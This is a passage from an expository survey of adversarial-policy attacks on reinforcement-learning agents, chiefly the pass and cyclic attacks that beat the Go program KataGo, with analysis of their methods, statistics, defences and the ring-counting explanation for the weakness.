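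To test whether the imitator mattered, Bui and colleagues blanked out the adversary's own view of the victim. In Sumo Humans, the Guo adversary's win rate fell from 36% to 1%, while the adversary with the enhanced imitator still won 66% of the time. The imitator makes its predictions from the state of the game, however, so the blinded adversary presumably still received information about the victim through it, which weakens this evidence. In Kick and Defend, the blinded and sighted win rates are identical for all five adversaries, which suggests that the blinding had no effect there.

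### Rewards written by a language model

The researchers above chose the adversary's goal themselves and used the same one against every victim. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to choose the goal. One copy of the model receives a description of the game and writes four candidate reward functions, and a separate adversary trains briefly on each. A second copy uses the training records to pick the best candidate, which the first copy uses to write four more. The process converged within four rounds and 32 calls to the model.

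The attacker cannot see the victim's weights, but it sees everything the victim observes, which an opponent in a real contest often could not. The method, called ARCS, then trains an extra policy to find the moments when a mistake most reduces the victim's score, by replacing the victim's action with a random one at a limited number of time steps. The adversary then trains further, earning a bonus at these moments when small changes in what the victim observes produce large changes in what it does.

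This step does not fit well with Jiang and colleagues' description of the attacker, who supposedly cannot interfere with the victim's actions. To find the critical moments this way, an attacker would need to run a copy of the victim in a simulator and interfere with its actions. The finished adversary would not need to do this.

ARCS succeeded more often than the older attacks in all three robot games and in three driving tasks. In the highway-merging task, for instance, ARCS succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 33% for an adversary rewarded only for winning and 38% for the Guo attack. The language model's rewards accounted for most of the gain, and the search for critical moments added between 3 and 7 points.

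Bui et al. and Jiang et al. each reran the two older attacks on the same three robot games, so readers can compare their results to check how stable the figures are.

| Attack | Who ran it | Kick and Defend | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for winning (Gleave) | Bui | 48% | 56% | 22% |
| Rewarded only for winning (Gleave) | Jiang | 68% | 51% | 37% |
| Difference of rewards (Guo) | Bui | 80% | 68% | 36% |
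| Difference of rewards (Guo) | Jiang | 80% | 74% | 51% |
| Enhanced imitator | Bui | 89% | 67% | 72% |
| ARCS | Jiang | 91% | 85% | 65% |

The two groups' results for the same attack differ by up to 20 points, about as much as the gap between many of the rival methods. Both groups also got far less than the 86% that Gleave and colleagues had published for the original attack in You Shall Not Pass. Part of that gap may exist because Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five adversaries. It would be rash to rank the two newest methods, which none of these papers tested against each other. The Guo attack's advantage over the original is better supported, because both groups found it in every game in the table.

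A higher win rate also need not mean that an attack found a deeper flaw. The reward that GPT-4o wrote for Sumo Humans encourages the adversary to keep its torso high and upright, control the ring and unbalance its opponent, and its emphasis shifts from stability to aggression as the adversary improves. A wrestler might be trained to do the same things, so some of the extra wins could come from an adversary that is better at sumo, unlike the kneeling adversary of 2019.

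Bui and colleagues also tried Gleave and colleagues' repair, mixed retraining, and it did less harm to normal play. After practising against the enhanced-imitator adversary, the kicker scored against it in 91% of episodes, up from 10%, and against a normal goalkeeper in 87%, up from 71%. The runner also improved against both adversarial and normal blockers, although the ant became worse at ordinary sumo. However, these victims had already met the adversaries they were tested against, and the earlier repair had failed against a new adversary.

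### One hostile member of a team

In all these attacks, the adversary is the victim's opponent. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), Simin Li and colleagues instead put the adversary inside a team of agents that had learned to work together. The attacker controls one member and, without access to the others' inner workings, trains it to draw them towards actions the attacker has chosen. The attack is named after the idea that a minority can sway a majority.

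Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise two objections to attacks that use a hostile team member. First, the attacker must either plant an agent in the team or take over an existing member. Second, a team may fail simply because it has lost a member's cooperation, even if the hostile member never influences the others. They report that making a single member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate severely in their own experiments. A fair test would therefore compare a trained hostile member with one that acts at random, as Gleave and colleagues did with their adversary, because only the difference between the two would measure influence.

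### A bystander as the attacker

Peng and colleagues' own attack uses neutral agents rather than opponents or teammates. These could be other cars on a highway, or neutral soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II while the victims fight someone else. The attacker cannot see the victims' observations, rewards or networks, or the full state of the game during play. It learns how the victims fared only when the episode ends.

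This leaves the adversaries with almost nothing to learn from during an episode, and a bystander has no score of its own to maximize. Peng and colleagues first list ways in which the victims could fail, chiefly by suffering damage or by running out of time, and weight them by importance. They then train a network with a memory, an LSTM, to estimate a reward at every step from what the neutral agents can see. It learns by reducing

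$$\left( R_{\text{end}} - \sum_{t} M(o_t) \right)^2$$

where *R_end* is the reward given at the end of the episode (large if the victims failed, zero if they succeeded), *o_t* is what the neutral agents observe at step *t*, and *M* is the network's estimate for that step. If a failure is worth 10, the estimates over the whole episode should add up to 10. Steps that regularly come before a failure end up with a larger share, and the adversaries learn to bring such steps about.

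The victims' win rates fell in all six tasks where Peng and colleagues tried the attack:

| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three victim cars and three attackers | 100% | 12% |
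| Intersection, one victim car and three attackers | 72% | 28% |

The attack cut win rates to 10% or less in the StarCraft tasks but not in the driving ones, although Peng and colleagues conclude that it did so everywhere. With eight soldiers on each side, the estimated rewards lowered the victims' win rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for the older kind of reward, and training with two attackers took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. In the hardest StarCraft task, where six units face eight, both kinds of reward lowered the win rate by about 90 points.

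Peng and colleagues' criticism of the team attack also applies to these figures. Three hostile cars around one victim at an intersection could be confusing its policy, or just blocking the road or driving into it, and the win rates do not separate these causes. A human driver might do no better in that situation. The attacker sees little in each episode, but it needs access to millions of episodes with a victim whose policy never changes. For a car, that means having the victim's software in a simulator.

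Most of the defences that Peng and colleagues tried either failed or made the victims much worse at normal play. In one StarCraft task, retraining the victims against three fixed attackers raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attacker from 95% to 35%. With CAMP, a defence designed for noise in an agent's input, the victim won 6% of one-against-one StarCraft games under attack. PATROL, which Guo and colleagues published in 2023 as a provable defence for two-player zero-sum games, kept the win rate on that task at 82%. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the win rate fell to 38%.

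## 2022: a trained attacker beats KataGo

The DeepMind attack was evidence against Gleave's expectation that tree search would protect a program, but the AlphaZero copy it beat had never played against humans. Wang and colleagues, a group that includes Gleave, estimated the copy's strength from its results against other programs. Depending on which program they used for comparison, the estimate ranged from the top 300 human players to slightly better than the best. For their own attack they chose KataGo, which plays far above human level and which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit. They found two ways to beat it, and discovered the more serious one only after patching KataGo against the other.

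### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly beside a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so a group with one liberty left is one move from capture.

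A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning the opponent can never capture it. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played in either one would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye stayed open. A surrounded group with no room for two eyes is dead unless it can capture some of the stones around it or connect to a living group of its own colour.

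A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules in Wang and colleagues' experiments, each side then scores one point for every stone it has on the board and one for every empty point that only its own stones enclose. Empty areas that border both colours count for neither side. White gets another 6.5 points because Black moves first. These computer rules skip the human step of agreeing which stones are dead. They remove only stones inside territory that the other side could hold even if it passed on every remaining turn, which KataGo's rules call pass-alive territory.

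### How strong KataGo is

Many amateurs and professionals use David Wu's open-source KataGo to practise and analyse games. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest network that had a reliable rating in 2022. Training it had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, about thirty times as much computation as the first main run in 2019.

To place this network on the scale of human ratings, the group used matches between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. On this scale the strongest human had 3,845 points, while KataGo had about 2,740 without search, 3,060 with 8 visits per move and 4,500 with 512. That last rating is 655 points above the strongest human's, which means winning about 98 games in 100. The group estimated that KataGo overtakes every human at around 128 visits. The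 calculation assumes that results between strong players are transitive. This assumption turned out to be false for one peculiar opponent, the attacker, but the estimates are a reasonable guide to how KataGo does against ordinary ones.

More direct evidence came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he lost one game and then won two, all with a two-stone handicap, which gives the weaker player extra stones on the board at the start. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values the handicap at roughly 18 points, more than Shin's winning margins of 4.5 and 11.5. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*,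 KataGo had previously dominated professionals at two stones and had won a fair number of games after giving them three or four.

Some analysts had thought that Shin might need six stones, so the gap between him and KataGo is probably smaller than they believed, although three games is a small sample. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with the two stones. He won by playing ordinary good Go. He built territory, kept the position simple, and in one game cut a large white group in two at the right moment. By contrast, the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained gets no head start against KataGo and plays badly.

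### Training against a frozen KataGo

The method combines the robot attack of 2019 with AlphaZero-style training. Wang and colleagues used KataGo's training system to train a new network, the adversary, but had it play against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. They call this victim-play. The adversary learns only from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

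The attacker has gray-box access, which anyone who can run a copy of a Go program also has. This access does not include KataGo's weights, so the group started the adversary from random weights. A random start also leaves the adversary freer to find odd strategies. The robot attack had made no progress when it started from a normal opponent. The adversary's network is small, and evaluating a position with it takes only about 1/48 as much arithmetic as with KataGo's network.

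A random network loses practically every game against KataGo, which would normally leave it with little to learn from. KataGo's training system avoids this problem by also training the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point of the board at the end, and lost games are as useful for this as won ones.

Before each move, the adversary runs a tree search of 600 visits. As in the DeepMind attack, the search picks the adversary's moves by the usual score and samples KataGo's replies from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. Suppose the adversary can threaten a large group that one quiet move would save. In an ordinary search, the simulated opponent finds that move, so the threat is rated as nearly worthless. But if KataGo's network gives the saving move a probability of only 2%, the simulated KataGo plays something else about 98% of the time, and the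 adversary's search rates the threat very highly.

The search also has to leave some positions out of its averages. The term *V(c)* in the usual score for a move *c* becomes a weighted average:

$$V(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\, \hat{V}(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

where *x* runs over the positions already examined below the move and *V̂(x)* is the estimate for each. The weight *w(x)* is 1 if the adversary is to move or the game is over, and 0 if KataGo is to move. The visit counts in the score leave out the same positions. The reason is presumably that the adversary's network never trains on positions where KataGo is to move, so its estimates there would be unreliable.

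Drawing replies straight from the network models KataGo inaccurately whenever KataGo uses search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for every reply. This models the victim properly, but each reply takes as many visits as KataGo uses for a real move. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the attacker's 600-visit search could need up to 2.5 million visits per move. They therefore trained with the network-only version and used the full-search version only for a few tests.

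The last part of the method is a curriculum, a series of opponents that get harder. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary can begin with an early, weak one and move on when it wins more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, it played ten older networks and then the strongest one, all of them without search. The group then let the victim search, first with 2 visits per move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072. At this stage the adversary had to win 75% of its games to move on.

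### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games after 20.4 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It had played about 92,000 games in training, compared with KataGo's 56.6 million.

The adversary takes one corner and scatters some stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. Any human player would call those stones dead, because KataGo could capture them if play went on. But KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the stones still on the board.

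Suppose the adversary plays Black and owns a corner of 60 points, with 25 more black stones scattered elsewhere, and KataGo has 50 white stones. Nearly all the empty points outside the corner lie in regions that border both colours, so they count for neither player. Black scores 60 + 25 = 85, and White scores 50 + 6.5 (komi) = 56.5. If the players had removed the 25 dead stones first, White would have had about 300 points.

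Wang and colleagues looked at 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move before the end, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points. In fact, KataGo was one move from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted the final scores almost exactly, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues think KataGo's network had not learned to do so because these games were so unlike the self-play games it was trained on.

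Much simpler opponents could exploit the same weakness in some cases. A script that plays random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search, mostly because White gets 6.5 extra points. An older KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to an opponent that played entirely at random.

A small amount of search stopped the pass attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had 8 visits per move. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search in full won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32. It therefore beat KataGo only at a playing strength that strong human professionals also reach.

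The group then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patched version was slightly weaker, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at 2,048 visits, and it kept playing long after games were decided.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share a few empty points, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Players should leave those points alone and pass if nothing else remains to be done, but the patched program is often not allowed to pass. Another adversary, started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions. In one example, the unpatched program passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5.

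### Did the pass attack only beat the scoring rules?

Human players would say KataGo had won those games, but it lost under the rules used in the experiment. Some people speculated that it passed early because its training or settings made it stop once the result was clear, as polite human players do. KataGo does have such options, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. They also point out that KataGo trained under several sets of rules, that its network receives the current rules as input, and that the rules in the experiment were the most common in its training.

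That answers the charge that the experiment was unfair, but the result is still not very alarming. Wu estimated that these rules made up only a few percent of the training data, or 10 to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details such as self-capture, so "most common" still means a minority. The network may have had too little practice to learn when passing is safe under these rules. It judged well who controlled which part of the board, and its mistake was about a convention that never troubles human players. The exploit Timbers and colleagues had found in their Go programs depended on the same convention. If the research had ended there, a sceptic could have said that both groups had found a quirk of computer scoring, and that Wang and colleagues' version failed against even a little search.

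### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the whole attack on the patched program. The new adversary wins by capturing stones, so its victories would count under any scoring rules. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds the KataGo stones encircling that group.

An expert player in the group analysed one game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, playing White, made poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to make a small square of stones in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspected that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is then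 so strong around the centre that it does not answer the adversary's moves there.

KataGo enclosed the square with a closed ring of connected stones, called a cyclic group. From move 74 the adversary linked up white stones outside the ring, taking more than a hundred moves to surround it. With white stones inside and around it, the ring could still have escaped by capturing some of them, making two eyes or connecting to another black group. The last chance to save it was at move 189, when one simple move would also have won the game by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, which lost the game, although play continued for another 109 moves.

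In most games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until very late, and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates are less extreme and change much more slowly.

The adversary gives away most of the board to set up one capture, and if the capture fails it has almost nothing left. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, lists ten games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

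The group's expert also studied ten games that the adversary had lost. In all ten, the adversary had made a ring or come within one stone of making one. In four, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo rescue it, in some cases because its search had assumed that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that also made sense as routine play by a side that is far ahead. These escapes are therefore weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger.

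Early in training, the adversary won through various small misjudgements by weak KataGo networks. After about 220 million training steps, it was surrounding large groups of any shape while leaving many of its own stones nearby open to capture. This worked well against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Rings became its main method at about 270 million steps. It began to win consistently against a victim that searches only towards 500 million steps, after it learned to make traps that take more moves to close.

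As the adversary got better at beating the strongest network, its win rate against the weakest one fell. Like human beginners, the weakest network tends to make needless defensive moves when it is ahead, and some of these moves happen to save the group under attack. Of the two programs that Timbers and colleagues attacked, the stronger was also easier to exploit.

### How much search helps

The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of 2022. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

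| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| None (no search) | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The adversary trained only against the patched version but also won against the unpatched one, so it was not exploiting some side effect of the patch. The win rates in the bottom two rows are rough because each comes from only 50 games. The true rate could plausibly lie between 69% and 91% at one million visits and between 58% and 84% at ten million, so these games alone cannot show that the last tenfold increase in visits helped KataGo. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the group split KataGo's search over 10 threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten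 million, which usually makes a program somewhat weaker for the same number of visits.

Even so, no program would normally search ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. In the match with Shin, KataGo could reportedly search 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move. If a variation is the same as a visit, ten million visits would have taken that machine about two hours per move.

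More search reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. It had chosen a losing move in all ten with the original 1,600 search visits, but found the right move in eight with 500,000.

The finished adversary had trained against victims with far more search and had partly adapted to this. The group compared 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits with 25 wins from the earlier set. KataGo lost the ring an average of 8.4 moves after its last chance to save itself, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games, so it had to look further ahead to see the loss coming. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and let it search each with a billion. It chose a losing move every time.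 These five cases suggest that no realistic amount of search comes close to removing the weakness, although infinite search would play perfectly.

The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more search did not help. Its advantage came from predicting KataGo's moves, and it needed little search of its own.

This attack took much more compute to train than the pass attack. Training used 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. Each game took so much compute because KataGo searched heavily in the later stages of training. The adversary from about halfway through training, at 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The compute percentages are probably a little too high, because the figure for KataGo's training is a lower bound.

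Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. Both programs ran at settings where the best humans almost never beat them.

### The amateur, the adversary and KataGo

Wang and colleagues set two conditions to distinguish an attack on KataGo from simply training a stronger Go program. The adversary had to take much less compute to train than KataGo, and its results had to be non-transitive, meaning that it should beat KataGo but lose to some ordinary player that KataGo beats.

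The ordinary player was one of the researchers, a Go novice, who easily beat the pass-attack adversary and beat the cyclic one by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The researchers then put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. KataGo at 4,096 visits would beat any of those opponents with ease, but it lost 97% of its games to the cyclic adversary.

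The comparison has a weakness, because the adversary's search assumed that its human opponents would reply as KataGo does. The adversary might have done better with a good model of each person. Wang and colleagues doubt the difference would be large, since the adversary already does much worse against KataGo networks other than the ones it trained on. In any case, a strong Go player could beat a novice without knowing the novice's habits.

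The cycle therefore runs from a beginner to one of the strongest programs in the world and back, although Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles shrink as skill rises. Their experiment could not have found this cycle because it used a 3×3 board, and the cyclic adversary wins only on boards of 12×12 or larger, where there is room to build a ring. Amateurs and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did.

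## 2023: people copy the attack, and researchers look for its cause

Wang and colleagues published the adversary's games, and Go players soon learned the attack from them. Several used it to beat KataGo, as well as programs that the adversary had hardly ever beaten. These wins made it unlikely that the weakness was unique to KataGo, and researchers began to ask what the separately built programs have in common.

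### From a trained network to a plan in words

The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. Even those few wins need an explanation, because a player of its beginner rank would normally never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert in the group, did far better. He studied the adversary's game records and then played on KGS, a public Go server, without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the group and the strongest program on the server at the time. He also gave it handicaps of 3, 5 and 9 stones, and won every time. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits of search per move.

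His game against KataGo at 100,000 visits shows how a human can carry out the plan. By move 36 he had built the small group that would end up inside the ring. By move 95 he had arranged the stones around it so that KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. In the nine-stone game, the program's handicap stones surrounded his inner group from the start, and his encirclement was full of holes when he finished it at move 141. The program could easily have made eyes inside it or captured key stones, but did neither. Throughout, Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for a single capture to decide the game.

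In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a forum thread on another Go server, players reduced the adversary's games to a short recipe. The attacker surrounds a ring of KataGo's stones from inside and outside, and KataGo does not defend it. One player killed a large KataGo group this way and still lost the game. The thread also contains a win, under Japanese rules, against a KataGo bot with 50 playouts (roughly, visits) per move. Under Japanese rules the players agree on which stones are dead, so the win did not depend on computer scoring. But with only 50 playouts, KataGo is not yet stronger than every human, so the game is better evidence that people could learn the trick from the records than that they could beat the program at full strength.

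Wang and colleagues list human wins by the same method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the attack also works on Golaxy. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, so an outsider could not train an adversary against their networks as Wang and colleagues had done with KataGo. An attacker can evidently learn the method on an open program and use it against a closed one. Neither list counts failed attempts, so the lists show how common the weakness is but not how reliably people can exploit it.

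The idea behind the attack transferred to other programs better than the adversary network did, mainly because the network had also learned KataGo's particular replies. When it played Leela Zero, its search still predicted those replies. Even among versions of KataGo, adversaries trained against an earlier or a later network each did best against the one they had trained on. When its predictions are wrong, the adversary has almost no ordinary skill to fall back on. Pelrine had a simple goal and could find another way to reach it if a program replied differently. He is also a strong player, so his results reflect both the idea and his skill. The forum player who killed the group but lost the game may have known the idea and had little skill beyond it.

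### Confident until the capture

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays near certainty until just before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues measured how wrong this is with a standard score for forecasts:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability that the forecast gave to the result that actually happened. A forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.69 whatever happens. If KataGo gives itself a 99% chance and then loses, *p* is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average loss was high for most of the game. It fell to about the level of ordinary self-play games only 40 to 50 moves before the end. That is consistent with a collapse at the moment of capture, because KataGo often plays on for a long time afterwards.

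The estimate does not always fall in one step. In one game it swung between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat from move 248 to move 272, during a ko fight. In a ko fight, the two sides take turns recapturing the same spot. In one of Pelrine's games against JBXKata005, the ring could no longer be saved at move 189, but the program did not resign until move 237, after he had captured it.

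The false confidence probably also weakens the search. When every move seems to lead to a certain win, the estimates *V(c)* in KataGo's move-selection formula are nearly equal, so the search spreads its visits over the moves roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network gives them. A move that saves the ring then gets no extra visits. A player in the OGS thread reported that, in a position from one of the adversary's games, KataGo spent at least 50 of its 10,000 visits on every legal move, even with the analysis setting that deliberately widens the search turned off. This fits the explanation, but it is only one position on a hobbyist's computer.

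### What more search repairs

Search can correct the network's error once the capture lies within the tree, because the actual loss of the stones then replaces the network's estimate. If the capture lies further ahead, the same network that misevaluates rings evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree, and the search averages those wrong values.

The positions that Wang and colleagues took from lost games follow this pattern. In one set of ten, KataGo corrected two of its mistakes with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with half a million. In six other positions, the decisive mistake came three moves before the capture. Half a million visits were enough to correct it in five of them. In the sixth, KataGo still went wrong with a million visits but found the right move with 2.5 million. More search therefore forces the attacker to build a longer trap. The finished adversary does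 this, and even a billion visits did not help KataGo against its traps.

Whole games are a less reliable test of the same question. The adversary simulates a KataGo that does not search, so a KataGo that searches more is harder to predict and could lose less often for that reason alone. More search might also lead KataGo to build fewer rings without judging them any better. Testing fixed positions avoids both problems because the ring is already on the board. Search only makes up for an error already in the network, so too little search is not the underlying cause.

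### Is it really the ring?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, knew something of the problem before the attack. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he writes that a couple of years earlier he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on groups that connect back to themselves, and that both struggled badly with them. In his view, the new development was a program that steered games towards such positions.

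Wu also checked whether the ring itself was responsible, since large capturing races and ko fights are hard for Go programs and either might have explained the losses. He took positions that KataGo misjudged and opened the ring while keeping the other relevant features, including the surrounded group inside, and the error disappeared.

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this check. They made pairs of boards, one with a closed ring and one without, that differ only in the colour or place of one stone, or in the colour of two neighbouring stones. The change does not affect the liberties, the best move or the fate of any group, and it changes the score by at most one point. In two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo's network gave the two boards very different evaluations. This is strong evidence that the closed ring triggers the error.

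### Wu's explanation: liberties counted more than once

Wu suggests that the network has learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. Put roughly, the shortcut is to begin at any stone, follow the group outwards in all directions, and add up the eyes and liberties on the way until every path ends. If the total is large enough, the network rates the group as alive. For liberties alone, this amounts to each stone *i* passing a count to its neighbour *j*:

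$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

where *ℓ_i* is the number of liberties that stone *i* adds and *k* runs over its other neighbours in the group. Take three stones in a row that add 2, 1 and 3 liberties. The middle stone receives a count of 2 from the left and 3 from the right, adds its own 1, and arrives at 6, which is correct.

Because a ring has no end, the counts keep going around it and add the same liberties again on every lap. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 4 liberties. After 40 steps, each stone has added up its own contribution and those of 40 stones in each direction. That makes 81 contributions, or just over four laps, so the total comes to about 16. A group with 16 liberties is rarely in danger, but this ring can be captured in four unanswered moves.

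Wu estimates that the shortcut works on more than 99.9% of positions from natural games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble. Some large rings are also alive despite the faulty count, because a ring can sometimes live with eyes that would be worthless in a group of another shape. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn the more difficult rule, which requires keeping track of the stones already counted.

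The explanation accounts for the overconfidence and for the effect of opening the ring. If it is right, KataGo should also overestimate the safety of its opponent's rings and sometimes fail to kill them. A post in the OGS thread describes a position with circular shapes in which KataGo started a complicated ko fight or played elsewhere when it could simply have killed a large group of the adversary's. The post does not make clear whether that group was the ring, so this is weak support.

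KataGo also misjudges some groups that are one stone short of a closed ring. This fits Wu's account less neatly, because a walk from stone to stone should end at the gap. Perhaps the network, like human players, treats stones as joined when the opponent has no good way to separate them. The trigger is well established, but the double counting remains a conjecture because no experiment has yet found it inside a network. Wu himself calls his account an oversimplification.

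### The activations at layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for the problem inside the network by recording its activations on the paired boards. Each main layer of KataGo's 2022 network has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, out of about 40, two or three channels differed across the entire board depending on whether the ring was closed. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference.

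As a control, the group used a pair in which the ring was already open on both boards. An equally small edit there did not affect those channels, so they were not responding to just any edit. In a pair where the ring was safe anyway, the difference was still visible but fainter. The group also compared nine successive versions of the network, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. On a board with a ring, the same channels stood out when the group compared the newest version with the 2022 one.

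The evidence does not establish that these channels are the source of the error. The retrained versions began to differ noticeably from the older ones at about layer 16, and more sharply at layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues accept that layer 26 may show only the effects of an earlier fault. A channel that carried KataGo's overall judgement of who is winning might look much the same. It would cover the whole board and change when the judgement changed, and its sign could flip with the player to move, as the sign of these activations did. The group did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed with them. The result gives researchers a place to look next, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the double counting.

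### A Go program without convolutions

KataGo and the other open programs on the list use convolutional networks, and the closed ones probably do too. A convolutional network computes the new values for each point from a small neighbourhood around it, usually three points by three, so information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour through many layers. The shortcut works the same way, so Wu suspected that convolutions make it easy to learn.

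Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of convolutions. The transformer divides the board into patches of two points by two, and in every layer each patch can use information directly from any other patch. The program kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and largely followed its training recipe. It learned only from games against itself, so it could not inherit the weakness from games played by a convolutional program.

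The transformer program is weaker than KataGo but strong enough for the test. Its estimated rating was 3,863 with 32,768 visits and 3,974 with 65,536. The highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. On KGS, the program peaked at ninth place over 1,000 ranked games. The project's page *Vision transformer* describes three games against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang, then lost to Ryan Li after making a mistake in a complicated corner pattern that had troubled earlier Go programs. It won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid the pattern.

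Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program playing with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary against the transformer program for 409 GPU-days, after which it won 78% of games even though the program now had 65,536 visits. The program was therefore vulnerable despite the adversary's low initial win rate. By the same reasoning, the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo probably reflect the adversary's lack of practice against those programs more than how well they judge rings.

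The transformer program's losses resembled the earlier ones. In one game, the adversary had its inner group in place by move 49, and the program closed a ring around it at move 248. The program captured the inner group at move 255, which would normally have ended the danger, but the adversary set up a new inner group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could not be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine, playing by hand, also beat the program with a ring attack.

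As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional program from scratch in the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this program at a high rate, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Both programs became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the convolutional one did so at a lower level of play, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

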